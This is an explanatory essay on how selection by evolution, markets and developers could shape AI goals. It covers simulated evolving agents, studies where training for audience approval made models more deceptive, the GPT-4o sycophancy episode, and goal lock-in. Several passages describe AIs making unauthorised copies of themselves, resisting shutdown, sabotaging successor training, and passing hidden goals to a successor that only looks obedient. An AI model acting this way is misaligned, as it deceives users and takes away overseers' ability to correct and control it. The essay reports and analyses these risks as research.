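In one set of experiments, the agents lived beside a beach. In a typical run where they could not sense direction, agents wandered inland, could not find their way back to the water and died, leaving their biomass on the land. The water ran short of biomass, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a run where the agents could sense direction, some began after about 150,000 steps to travel inland for biomass and return to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population remained stable until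 the run ended at step 2,000,000.

In the largest world, this foraging evolved in all four runs with a compass and in one of the four without. Smaller populations were more likely to die out. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) explains that early accidents or harmful mutations could wipe out a useful behaviour in a small world, while larger populations had time to recover. If a few AIs escaped human control, they might also die out before selection had much effect on them.

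Some agents could also attack. An agent that died left behind the resources it was carrying, and its killer could eat them. Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see the squares around them with agents that couldn't. The agents with vision attacked less often, but about 75% of their attacks killed another agent. The blind agents were usually less accurate, although they sometimes killed at high rates too, perhaps because they gathered in dense clusters.

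This supports Hendrycks's claim that selfish behaviour needs no intent, since these agents were far too simple to have a plan. But the researchers had given them the ability to attack and made killing a source of food, so it isn't surprising that attacks persisted. Better senses led to fewer attacks, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more violent.

The experiment was not a model of the AI industry, because people decide which commercial AIs get to reproduce and no person made that decision for the agents. John says that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, wants to find out what an environment and its agents need for certain behaviours to emerge, and is not trying to develop a new way of building AI systems in the near term.

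### Could AIs go feral?

The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI, and the main dispute is about how easily one could turn into the other.

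According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists and their critics agree that people worry too much about AI reaching human-level intelligence. A virus can be very dangerous without any intelligence. But in a commentary in the journal that published the biologists' paper, Boudry argued that they had overstated how close AI is to dangerous natural selection.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 realistic tests and sees no failures. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the AI handles 100 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day.

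Müller and colleagues also cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They do not attribute these abilities to evolution, but think the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

Copying alone would not be enough, because if an AI made only exact copies of itself, as most computer viruses do, selection would have no differences to act on. The copies would need to vary in ways that affected their success and that their own copies inherited. The Darwin Gödel Machine has shown that a coding agent can rewrite the code around its language model and pass the changes on, though people provided its computers and its rule for choosing parents. Outside such a system, the agents would also have to obtain computing power and keep people from shutting them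 down.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that AIs that escaped human control might still avoid blind evolution, because intelligent AIs could plan their own successors. This is plausible within one lineage. But if several lineages competed for computing power, those that expanded fastest would become more common, even if each planned its own changes. Market selection acts between companies in the same way, although companies also plan their own changes.

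The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a way to measure when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to require such controls. They would assess both the model and the whole system around it. The same language model might pose almost no risk of this kind in a chat window, but a considerable one if it could rent servers, start copies of itself and rewrite their instructions.

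## What has the market for AI rewarded so far?

People still decide which commercial AIs spread, so the market can affect AIs' goals only through their choices. Users choose between models, AI companies choose which models to release, and investors and large customers choose between companies. Each group's choices could affect a model's goals in a different way.

| Who chooses | What they can see | How the choice could affect a model's goals |
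|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether they like an answer, and often whether it works | The company trains on their ratings, or builds successors to the models they prefer |
| AI companies | Test scores, trials with users, staff opinions | The released model becomes the starting point for the next one |
| Investors and large customers | Revenue, growth, reputation | Favoured companies train more models, and others change their policies to attract money |

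Users have the most direct influence, because a company can use a thumbs-up as a reward in training. Investors rarely care how a model answers a particular question, but they can still affect its goals. If they favour fast-growing companies, a company might release its model a month early and skip a slow test for deception. A model that would have failed the test could then reach the public, even though no investor wanted a deceptive model.

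### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training models directly on market feedback. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news stories, and were instructed to stay truthful.

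For sales, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model reads a real product description and writes two pitches, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated customers compare the pitches, write down their thoughts and choose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays all the customers, using a different life story for each.
3. Gradient descent makes the model more likely to write the pitch that most customers preferred. The researchers discard the other pitch.
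4. In a second version of the method, the model also learns to predict what the customers thought.

El and Zou trained each model on 1,024 products, candidates or news stories and tested it on another 1,024. The simulated audience compared the trained model's messages with the original model's, and GPT-4o checked them for false or misleading claims. The second version of the method usually won over the audience better, with these results:

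| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

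Deception rose in five of the six cases. Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, and more social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

The abstract's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, make the trade-off look tidier than it was because they come from different versions of the training method. The sales figure is also a gain of 6.3 percentage points over an even split, not growth in sales.

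Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more among 1,024 pitches. Even if each of those turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Qwen's false social-media posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, which could explain more of its gain, but less than half.

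So the deception was probably largely a side effect of learning to persuade. That means a company that checks its models could perhaps remove most of the deception without losing many sales. A company that looked only at sales would have no reason to check.

### What a simulated audience can't do

A simulated customer reads two pitches and picks one, but it never receives the product, so it can't discover that a watch case advertised as silicone is made of something else and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem. Real sellers also face returns, bad reviews and consumer-protection law.

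El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports using the simulation as a guide to first impressions, but the participants didn't receive the products either.

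The rise in deception also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of life stories, the models again won more often. Misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average relative to the original models. But false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the broad result that training for approval can make a model less honest seems more reliable than any single figure.

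The experiment mixes the two levels in Kokotajlo's table. The audience's preferences belong with the market, in the not-so-local row, but they reached the models through gradient descent, which is local. This gives the preferences more influence than a choice between finished models would. Picking the better of two models supplies at most one bit of information, while picking the better of two pitches for each of 1,024 products supplies up to 1,024 bits, and the customers' written thoughts add more.

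It's less clear that the models' goals changed. A model that makes up a claim that a product is silicone may have come to care about winning customers, or it may have learned that good pitches mention materials. The experiment measured the models' messages, which fit either explanation.

Companies can also block this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's training service rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social-media engagement.

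### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

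The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

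Before the release, the candidate did well on OpenAI's fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Spec discouraged it.

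OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, despite testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. After two days of watching how people used the new version, it changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Users' approval therefore affected this update twice. Their ratings helped shape the model during training, and their responses in the A/B test then helped persuade the company to choose it over the other version. Only the second effect is selection between variants, but the two reinforced each other because the A/B test partly measured the approval that the company had just trained the model to earn. This made a good result weaker evidence of quality, as with any test that a developer also trains on.

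The withdrawal was also selection, since OpenAI dropped one version and returned to another, but this time the company used different criteria. It then added tests for sycophancy to its process and said that problems such as deception could block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

### Why GPT-4o came back

Many users still liked GPT-4o after OpenAI restored the earlier version. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, as it released GPT-5, many users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers.

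When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI added that this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which it worked on personality and gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

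OpenAI reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) says that programmers could still use it through the API, the company's service for building on its models. A few users who did not want to lose GPT-4o tried to recreate it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

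The 0.1% figure may understate how much people wanted the model. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, that total includes people on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o. And 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in the spring of 2025 would be half a million people.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o helped keep it in ChatGPT for about six months longer. This is a mild real example of what Hendrycks expects, which is that AIs will spread if people find them hard to switch off. But the attachment only delayed GPT-4o's retirement, and there is no sign that the model was trying to make users attached.

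Warmth probably also persisted in later models. It didn't have to pass through inherited parameters, because OpenAI heard what users missed and deliberately worked on it in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In Price's equation, this deliberate change belongs mostly to the transmission term. An animal breeder who lost a friendly breed would need to find other friendly animals to breed from, but an AI developer can restore a trait because customers ask for it.

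But a model can be warm without flattering users, just as a good doctor can be warm while giving bad news. OpenAI's account shows that the company kept trying to make its models pleasant to talk to, but not that the April update's readiness to agree survived. Warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in practice, since users who reward warmth will often reward agreement too. If a trait did persist because of user demand, it was a manner of speaking, which is quite different from a goal.

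### OpenAI's new structure

Investors can also get a company to change without replacing it. OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In 2025 it turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and removed the cap. Investors had a strong bargaining position because a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

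OpenAI's investors and managers first proposed a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control, but the company dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the board and received about a quarter of the shares.

OpenAI changed its own structure under pressure rather than being displaced by a rival with a better one, and most of its staff, models and code stayed the same. The restructuring resembles the hospital conversions, whose mixed results for patients give little reason to expect a particular change in OpenAI's models. The new structure could affect the models' goals only through later decisions, such as how much to spend on alignment or when to release a model.

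### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

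Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

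Whether this argument works depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If the most careful one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls from four points to three. But if the others take its customers, hurry, and add 1.4 points each, the total rises to 4.2. In this invented example, the pause increases the total risk if each rival's risk rises by more than a third.

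Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. The capability levels were hard to apply because a model could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge without anyone being sure it was dangerous. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model's parameters from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any single company to provide.

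The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that since its second version, the policy had contained a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They describe the revision partly as a change of starting point, from strong future safeguards that Anthropic might weaken if others did not match them to weaker ones that it will strengthen if it has a clear lead or if its rivals strengthen theirs. The revision did not lower the safeguards already in place.

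Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first because it makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They came to view it more positively after weighing the regular risk reports that the new version requires. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

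The timing of Anthropic's policy change matters most for testing the analogy with market selection. Selection acts only on results that have already happened, but according to the 2026 policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses and the others carry on, "has not yet arisen". If selection had been at work here, a developer would have paused, lost its customers and shrunk. Anthropic instead predicted that outcome and changed its policy to avoid it. A company that plans ahead can therefore give up a principle it expects to be costly before any company has lost business by holding it, and perhaps even if none ever would have.

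To outsiders, a sincere and correct argument that pausing alone would be harmful looks much like rationalising, which Kokotajlo lists among the things that can happen to a mission. Williams and Freund think the underlying problem is real, which counts in favour of Anthropic's reasoning. A better check would be whether Anthropic keeps its promises for cases where the argument does not apply. For example, it promised to delay development if it had a significant lead and could not make a strong case that the risk was contained.

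Dropping the pledge may change which models people can use, though it doesn't directly change any model's goals, since the policy concerns catastrophic risk in general. Version 3.0 added a risk category for AIs that could sabotage important work, including the training of their own successors. If Anthropic released such a model without being able to rule out sabotage, any hidden goals it had would be more likely to reach later models.

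### When safety pays

Customers will pay for honesty when dishonesty costs them money. Suppose two AI systems each prepare 1,000 tax returns for an accounting firm, and each fails on 40. One reports its failures, and staff fix them for £50 each, or £2,000 in total. The other claims to have finished everything, and each hidden error later costs the firm £2,000, or £80,000 for all 40. Once the firm notices the difference, it will pay much more for the honest system.

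A person who asks ChatGPT whether a poem is any good loses no money if the answer is flattering, which may be why sycophancy did well in OpenAI's trial. Business buyers probably favour reliability more than casual users do, but only where they notice errors and lose money because of them.

Safeguards against misuse by others are harder to sell, since most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. Anthropic nonetheless tightened its security in May 2025 and began using filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It describes the cost to the company as reasonable, and has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors were evidently willing to fund a company with these protections, though this doesn't show that they valued them.

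Safety practices have also spread by imitation, which does not require the companies without them to fail. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. But imitation can spread weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to drop their own commitments.

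### Rivals who agreed to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers should slow the improvement of their models when safeguards cannot keep up. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that he blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that all three did so within nine hours and described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost.

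The executives had new evidence to respond to. In 2023, when models could not yet act as capable agents, Amodei saw little point in slowing down. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes the change partly to incidents in 2026 in which existing models behaved unexpectedly on real computer systems. Two Anthropic employees had also recently resigned and criticised the industry's approach to safety. Skilled staff are scarce, so their choice of employer may put pressure on a company, much as investors' decisions do.

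No company had grown or shrunk because of its views on pacing, so this was again a change of course, made by several competitors at once. Natural selection has no close counterpart to this kind of coordination, since two competing strains of bacteria can't agree to divide more slowly.

Such an agreement is hard to keep because each company would gain by carrying on while the others slowed down. Amodei wanted governments to waive antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to coordinate. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down* reports that Altman did not think companies needed to wait for a waiver before starting work, and that the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

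Some of the promises would at least make cheating easier to notice. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reports that he thought it was a bad time to do so because of the safety concerns, and that he said the company felt no pressure about it. If that is true, investors have less hold over OpenAI than its 2025 funding terms suggested.

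The agreement could also change what Anthropic's policy requires. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to match its competitors' safety if all those close to building a highly capable model could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would delay its own work until it could match them. If competitors became more careful, the policy, which Anthropic had loosened because of competition, would therefore become stricter.

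## Will selection keep acting on AI goals, or will the goals become fixed first?

Selection can change AI goals only while goals differ between AIs and can change from one generation to the next. A reader who commented on Kokotajlo's forecast expected selection to continue indefinitely. He or she argued that the goals of the first very capable AIs are interesting only at first, because in the long run the AIs that survive will be the ones trying to survive.

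Kokotajlo disagreed. He expects AIs to become clever enough to lock in their values, probably within a few years. People might also learn to align AIs well enough to lock in whatever values those people chose. Either way, the important question would be which goals the AIs have at that point.

The reader doubted that every AI's goals would become fixed, because many companies are building many kinds of AI. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, the company also keeps training Agent-3 on new data and tasks, which could easily change its goals.

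### Does survival favour a wish to survive?

Selection on AI goals can continue in the long run even if most AIs have fixed goals. Suppose 99% of AIs have fixed goals and stay constant in number, while the other 1%, whose goals keep changing, double in number every year. The AIs with changing goals will outnumber the rest within seven years. So fixing the goals of most AIs isn't enough to stop selection unless those AIs, or people, can hold back the others.

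Even a small chance that an AI's locked-in goals will change also adds up over time. If the chance is 0.1% each year, the goals have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Goals that lead an AI to protect and copy itself are more likely to last, so they are more likely to be among those that remain after a very long time.

But the same kind of reasoning can support lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, points out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. At 1% a year, the chance passes 50% after 69 years and 99% after about 460. Even if stable states had a 0.1% chance of ending each year, society would spend about 91% of its time in them. The outcome depends on how easily goals become fixed and how easily fixed goals can change again, so a long future doesn't by itself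 favour either outcome.

Selection that favors AIs that survive may not favor AIs that value survival for its own sake. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible over the next thousand years has good reason to stay switched on, gather computing power and make copies of itself. It might survive just as well as an AI that valued survival itself, and selection would then have little effect on which of the two goals became more common.

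An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task and stop would be at a greater disadvantage under selection. It could still remain common if people kept making it, as they keep breeding dogs.

### Storing a goal exactly

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that goals could stay fixed. It argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve complicated values exactly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The paper says much less about whether anyone will do this.

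The easiest part of keeping an AI's goals fixed is storing them without errors. A computer can keep several copies of the data, compare them regularly, and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Practical error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with far less extra storage.

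Long calculations also need protection, because small errors can build up over many steps. A computer can run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed per step grows only in proportion to log w, where w is the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

Error correction relies on errors being independent. A fire could destroy every copy in a building at once, so an institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

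An institution could also store a mind, such as an AI, instead of a document. The people who wrote the Bible left too little detail for anyone to determine what they would have thought about modern technology, but the institution could restart the AI and ask it. This would help with a sentence like "Always be honest", which two models can learn to interpret differently. The institution would store the sentence with a model that already interprets it as intended.

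### How a goal could change without a copying error

Storing an AI perfectly keeps its goals fixed only while it isn't learning. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals if they aren't separate from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, which experience can change. Goals also depend on concepts, so when an AI's understanding of a concept changes, its goals may change too.

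If the charitable hospital described earlier let an AI run its admissions, ten years of tight budgets might lead the AI to interpret "everyone who needs care" more narrowly, even if no copying error occurred.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to deal with this. The hospital could restart the AI as it was ten years ago, tell it about a difficult case and ask what to do. It could consult several copies and give each the facts in a different order, in case the order affects the answer. For routine work, it could return the AI to a tested state every night. Where the AI needs long experience, copies with less experience could supervise it and block anything disastrous.

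Voting among copies works well against random changes. If each of nine copies independently has a 10% chance of having drifted, a majority will be wrong only about once in 1,100 votes. But if all nine hear an argument that changes every copy's mind, they will all agree and the vote won't detect the change.

An institution that was very worried about such arguments could prevent its AIs from hearing them. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress so that its AIs never faced a situation they had not already considered. Few institutions could do this without falling behind rivals that kept improving.

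That is one reason the argument assumes a dominant institution whose economic and military power nobody can challenge. It also assumes that people can align AIs, though such an institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AIs would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban better ones. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses high confidence about preserving information and preventing disruption, but less confidence about aligning AIs and preventing drift.

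None of this shows that lock-in is only a few years away. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that highly stable institutions might take more time to develop after AGI arrives. They could also become stable gradually, aiming at first to last a few decades and later investing in greater stability.

Some AI goals are already fixed in a limited sense, because companies usually don't change a model's parameters after releasing it and can copy them exactly. But they later replace the model with one that may have different goals. To fix a goal across generations of models, someone would have to either prevent these replacements or ensure that each new model has the old goal.

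### Exact copies and locked rivals

Selection can't act on exact copies of one AI because there are no differences between them, as is the case with most computer viruses. If people switched off nine million of ten million copies, for whatever reason, the remaining million would have the same goals as before.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies could still come to differ by being used in different settings, though frequent resets would limit this.

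Selection can still act on goals if several developers, or several AIs, each lock in different ones. Each lock removes variation within one group of copies but preserves the variation between groups. If the groups compete, those with some goals may grow faster than those with others. The average goal can then change even if no individual AI's goals do, because the faster-growing groups come to make up a larger share of all AIs.

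This could take centuries, as with the hospital company that spent part of its return on its mission, but a locked goal might last that long. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. The first grows by 10% a year, and the second grows by 9% because its locked goal makes it spend a tenth of its gains on helping people alive today. After a thousand years, the first will have more than 9,000 times the resources of the second.

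The generous AI wouldn't necessarily fall behind. If it cared equally about people in every century, it could reinvest everything for now and help many more people later. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the related point that competition would hardly favour some values over others if AIs were equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals. Selection between AIs with locked goals would then mostly penalise goals that require using resources now.

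Principles are often like this, since an AI can't postpone being honest. Another reader of Kokotajlo's forecast wanted to distinguish goals about outcomes from virtues and rules, because an AI with a slightly wrong virtue might be less dangerous than one maximising a slightly wrong outcome. If so, competition between AIs with fixed goals could weaken some of the safer kinds of goal. Honesty might still survive where it is profitable, as it would be for the accounting firm's AI that reported its mistakes.

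This competition would end if one group became dominant enough to hold back the others, or if rivals agreed to stop. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values might jointly build AIs that embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it, which would make it easier for the groups to trust each other's promises. They would first have to be confident that the AIs had the agreed goals.

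So the reader and Kokotajlo could both be right about different things. Each AI could keep its goals forever while the mix of AIs kept changing. Kokotajlo's question would still matter, because selection could act only on the goals that existed at lock-in.

### How many generations of AI fit into a human one?

If lock-in is still some way off, selection can keep acting until then, and AI generations are short. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives dates for three of the company's leading models: Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The gaps are six and five months, or about 2.2 generations a year.

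The pace may be faster inside the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased models whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. On those dates, a model finished training roughly every five or six weeks.

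| | Length of a generation | Generations in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 years | 1 |
| Anthropic's leading models, 2025–26 | 5.5 months | about 44 |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, mid-2026 | 5–6 weeks | about 190 |

These counts are rough. Anthropic released other models between the three leading ones, so counting every version would give more generations. The unreleased models may not descend from one another, in which case they aren't successive generations. A few months of releases are also a weak basis for a 20-year figure.

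Even an exact count of generations wouldn't measure how much selection had taken place. A developer that trains one model, releases it, and trains the next from scratch can go through 44 generations without choosing between finished models.

The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how far selecting for programming would shift a goal. Suppose a developer picks the best programmer of four finished models in each generation. On average, the winner will be about one standard deviation better than the mean at programming. If the correlation between programming and some goal is 0.1, the winner will be about 0.1 standard deviations above the mean on that goal. With a heritability of 0.3, the goal shifts by about 0.03 standard deviations in the next generation. If new differences between models keep appearing, it shifts by about 1.4 over 44 generations, which the mice bred for curiosity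 would match in seven.

If nothing about a model's goal carries over to the next model, selection produces no cumulative change in goals, however many generations there are. The developer may also change what it selects for. If it favours agreeable models one year and blunt ones the next, the effects may largely cancel out.

Each time a developer replaces a model, a goal it meant to keep may be lost or change in meaning. If each replacement has a 95% chance of preserving a goal, the goal has only about a 10% chance of lasting through 44 replacements. If each has a 99.9% chance, the goal has a 96% chance of lasting. Rapid replacement can therefore change goals a great deal even when there is almost no selection, unless each replacement preserves goals very reliably.

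### Who selects when AIs do the research?

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new AI systems. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have not reached it, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not know how to achieve it safely.

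Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and then developing, testing and deploying a solution.

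AIs can contribute to research by proposing changes or by deciding which changes to keep, and deciding would give them more control over selection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. So AIs at OpenAI were helping to produce changes, while people chose which ones to keep.

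OpenAI published an update in November under the same main title. That update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have become better at picking tasks that suit the agents, which would explain part of the rise.

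According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on the first stage of training developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Post-training is where a developer most directly rewards the behaviour it wants, so on this account people were still devising the changes most likely to be aimed at the model's goals.

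Anthropic tested whether Claude could make some of the smaller choices. It collected 129 moments in research sessions when a person had chosen an unhelpful direction, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. This judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

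In another test, Claude agents ran a whole project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

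METR's outside review supports the view that AI mostly assists. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that figure. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company did not want to show others how to go faster.

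Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish, a weakness that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had pointed out in January.

Human supervision can also decline without anyone deciding to hand over control. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated system flagged about 100,000 records of their work each week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. People still made the final judgement on those 50, but software had selected them.

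### Selection with foresight

An AI that designed its successor could reject a design without building it. Natural selection can't do this, because an animal has to exist before its traits can affect how many offspring it leaves. A capable AI could, for example, reject a design because it predicted that the reward would make its successor deceptive. It could also look for a design that would produce a particular goal, and if it understood training well enough, it might find one in a single generation.

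If an AI built its own successor, the result would depend on what the AI was trying to achieve. If it shared its developer's goals, it would look for a successor that shared them too, and might find faults that people had missed. If it only wanted a high score on the tests it had been given, it might build a successor that was excellent at programming and accept whatever goals that successor had. If it had goals of its own, it might try to pass them on while making its successor look obedient. In that last case, people could lose control of the successor's goals even if they still controlled its release.

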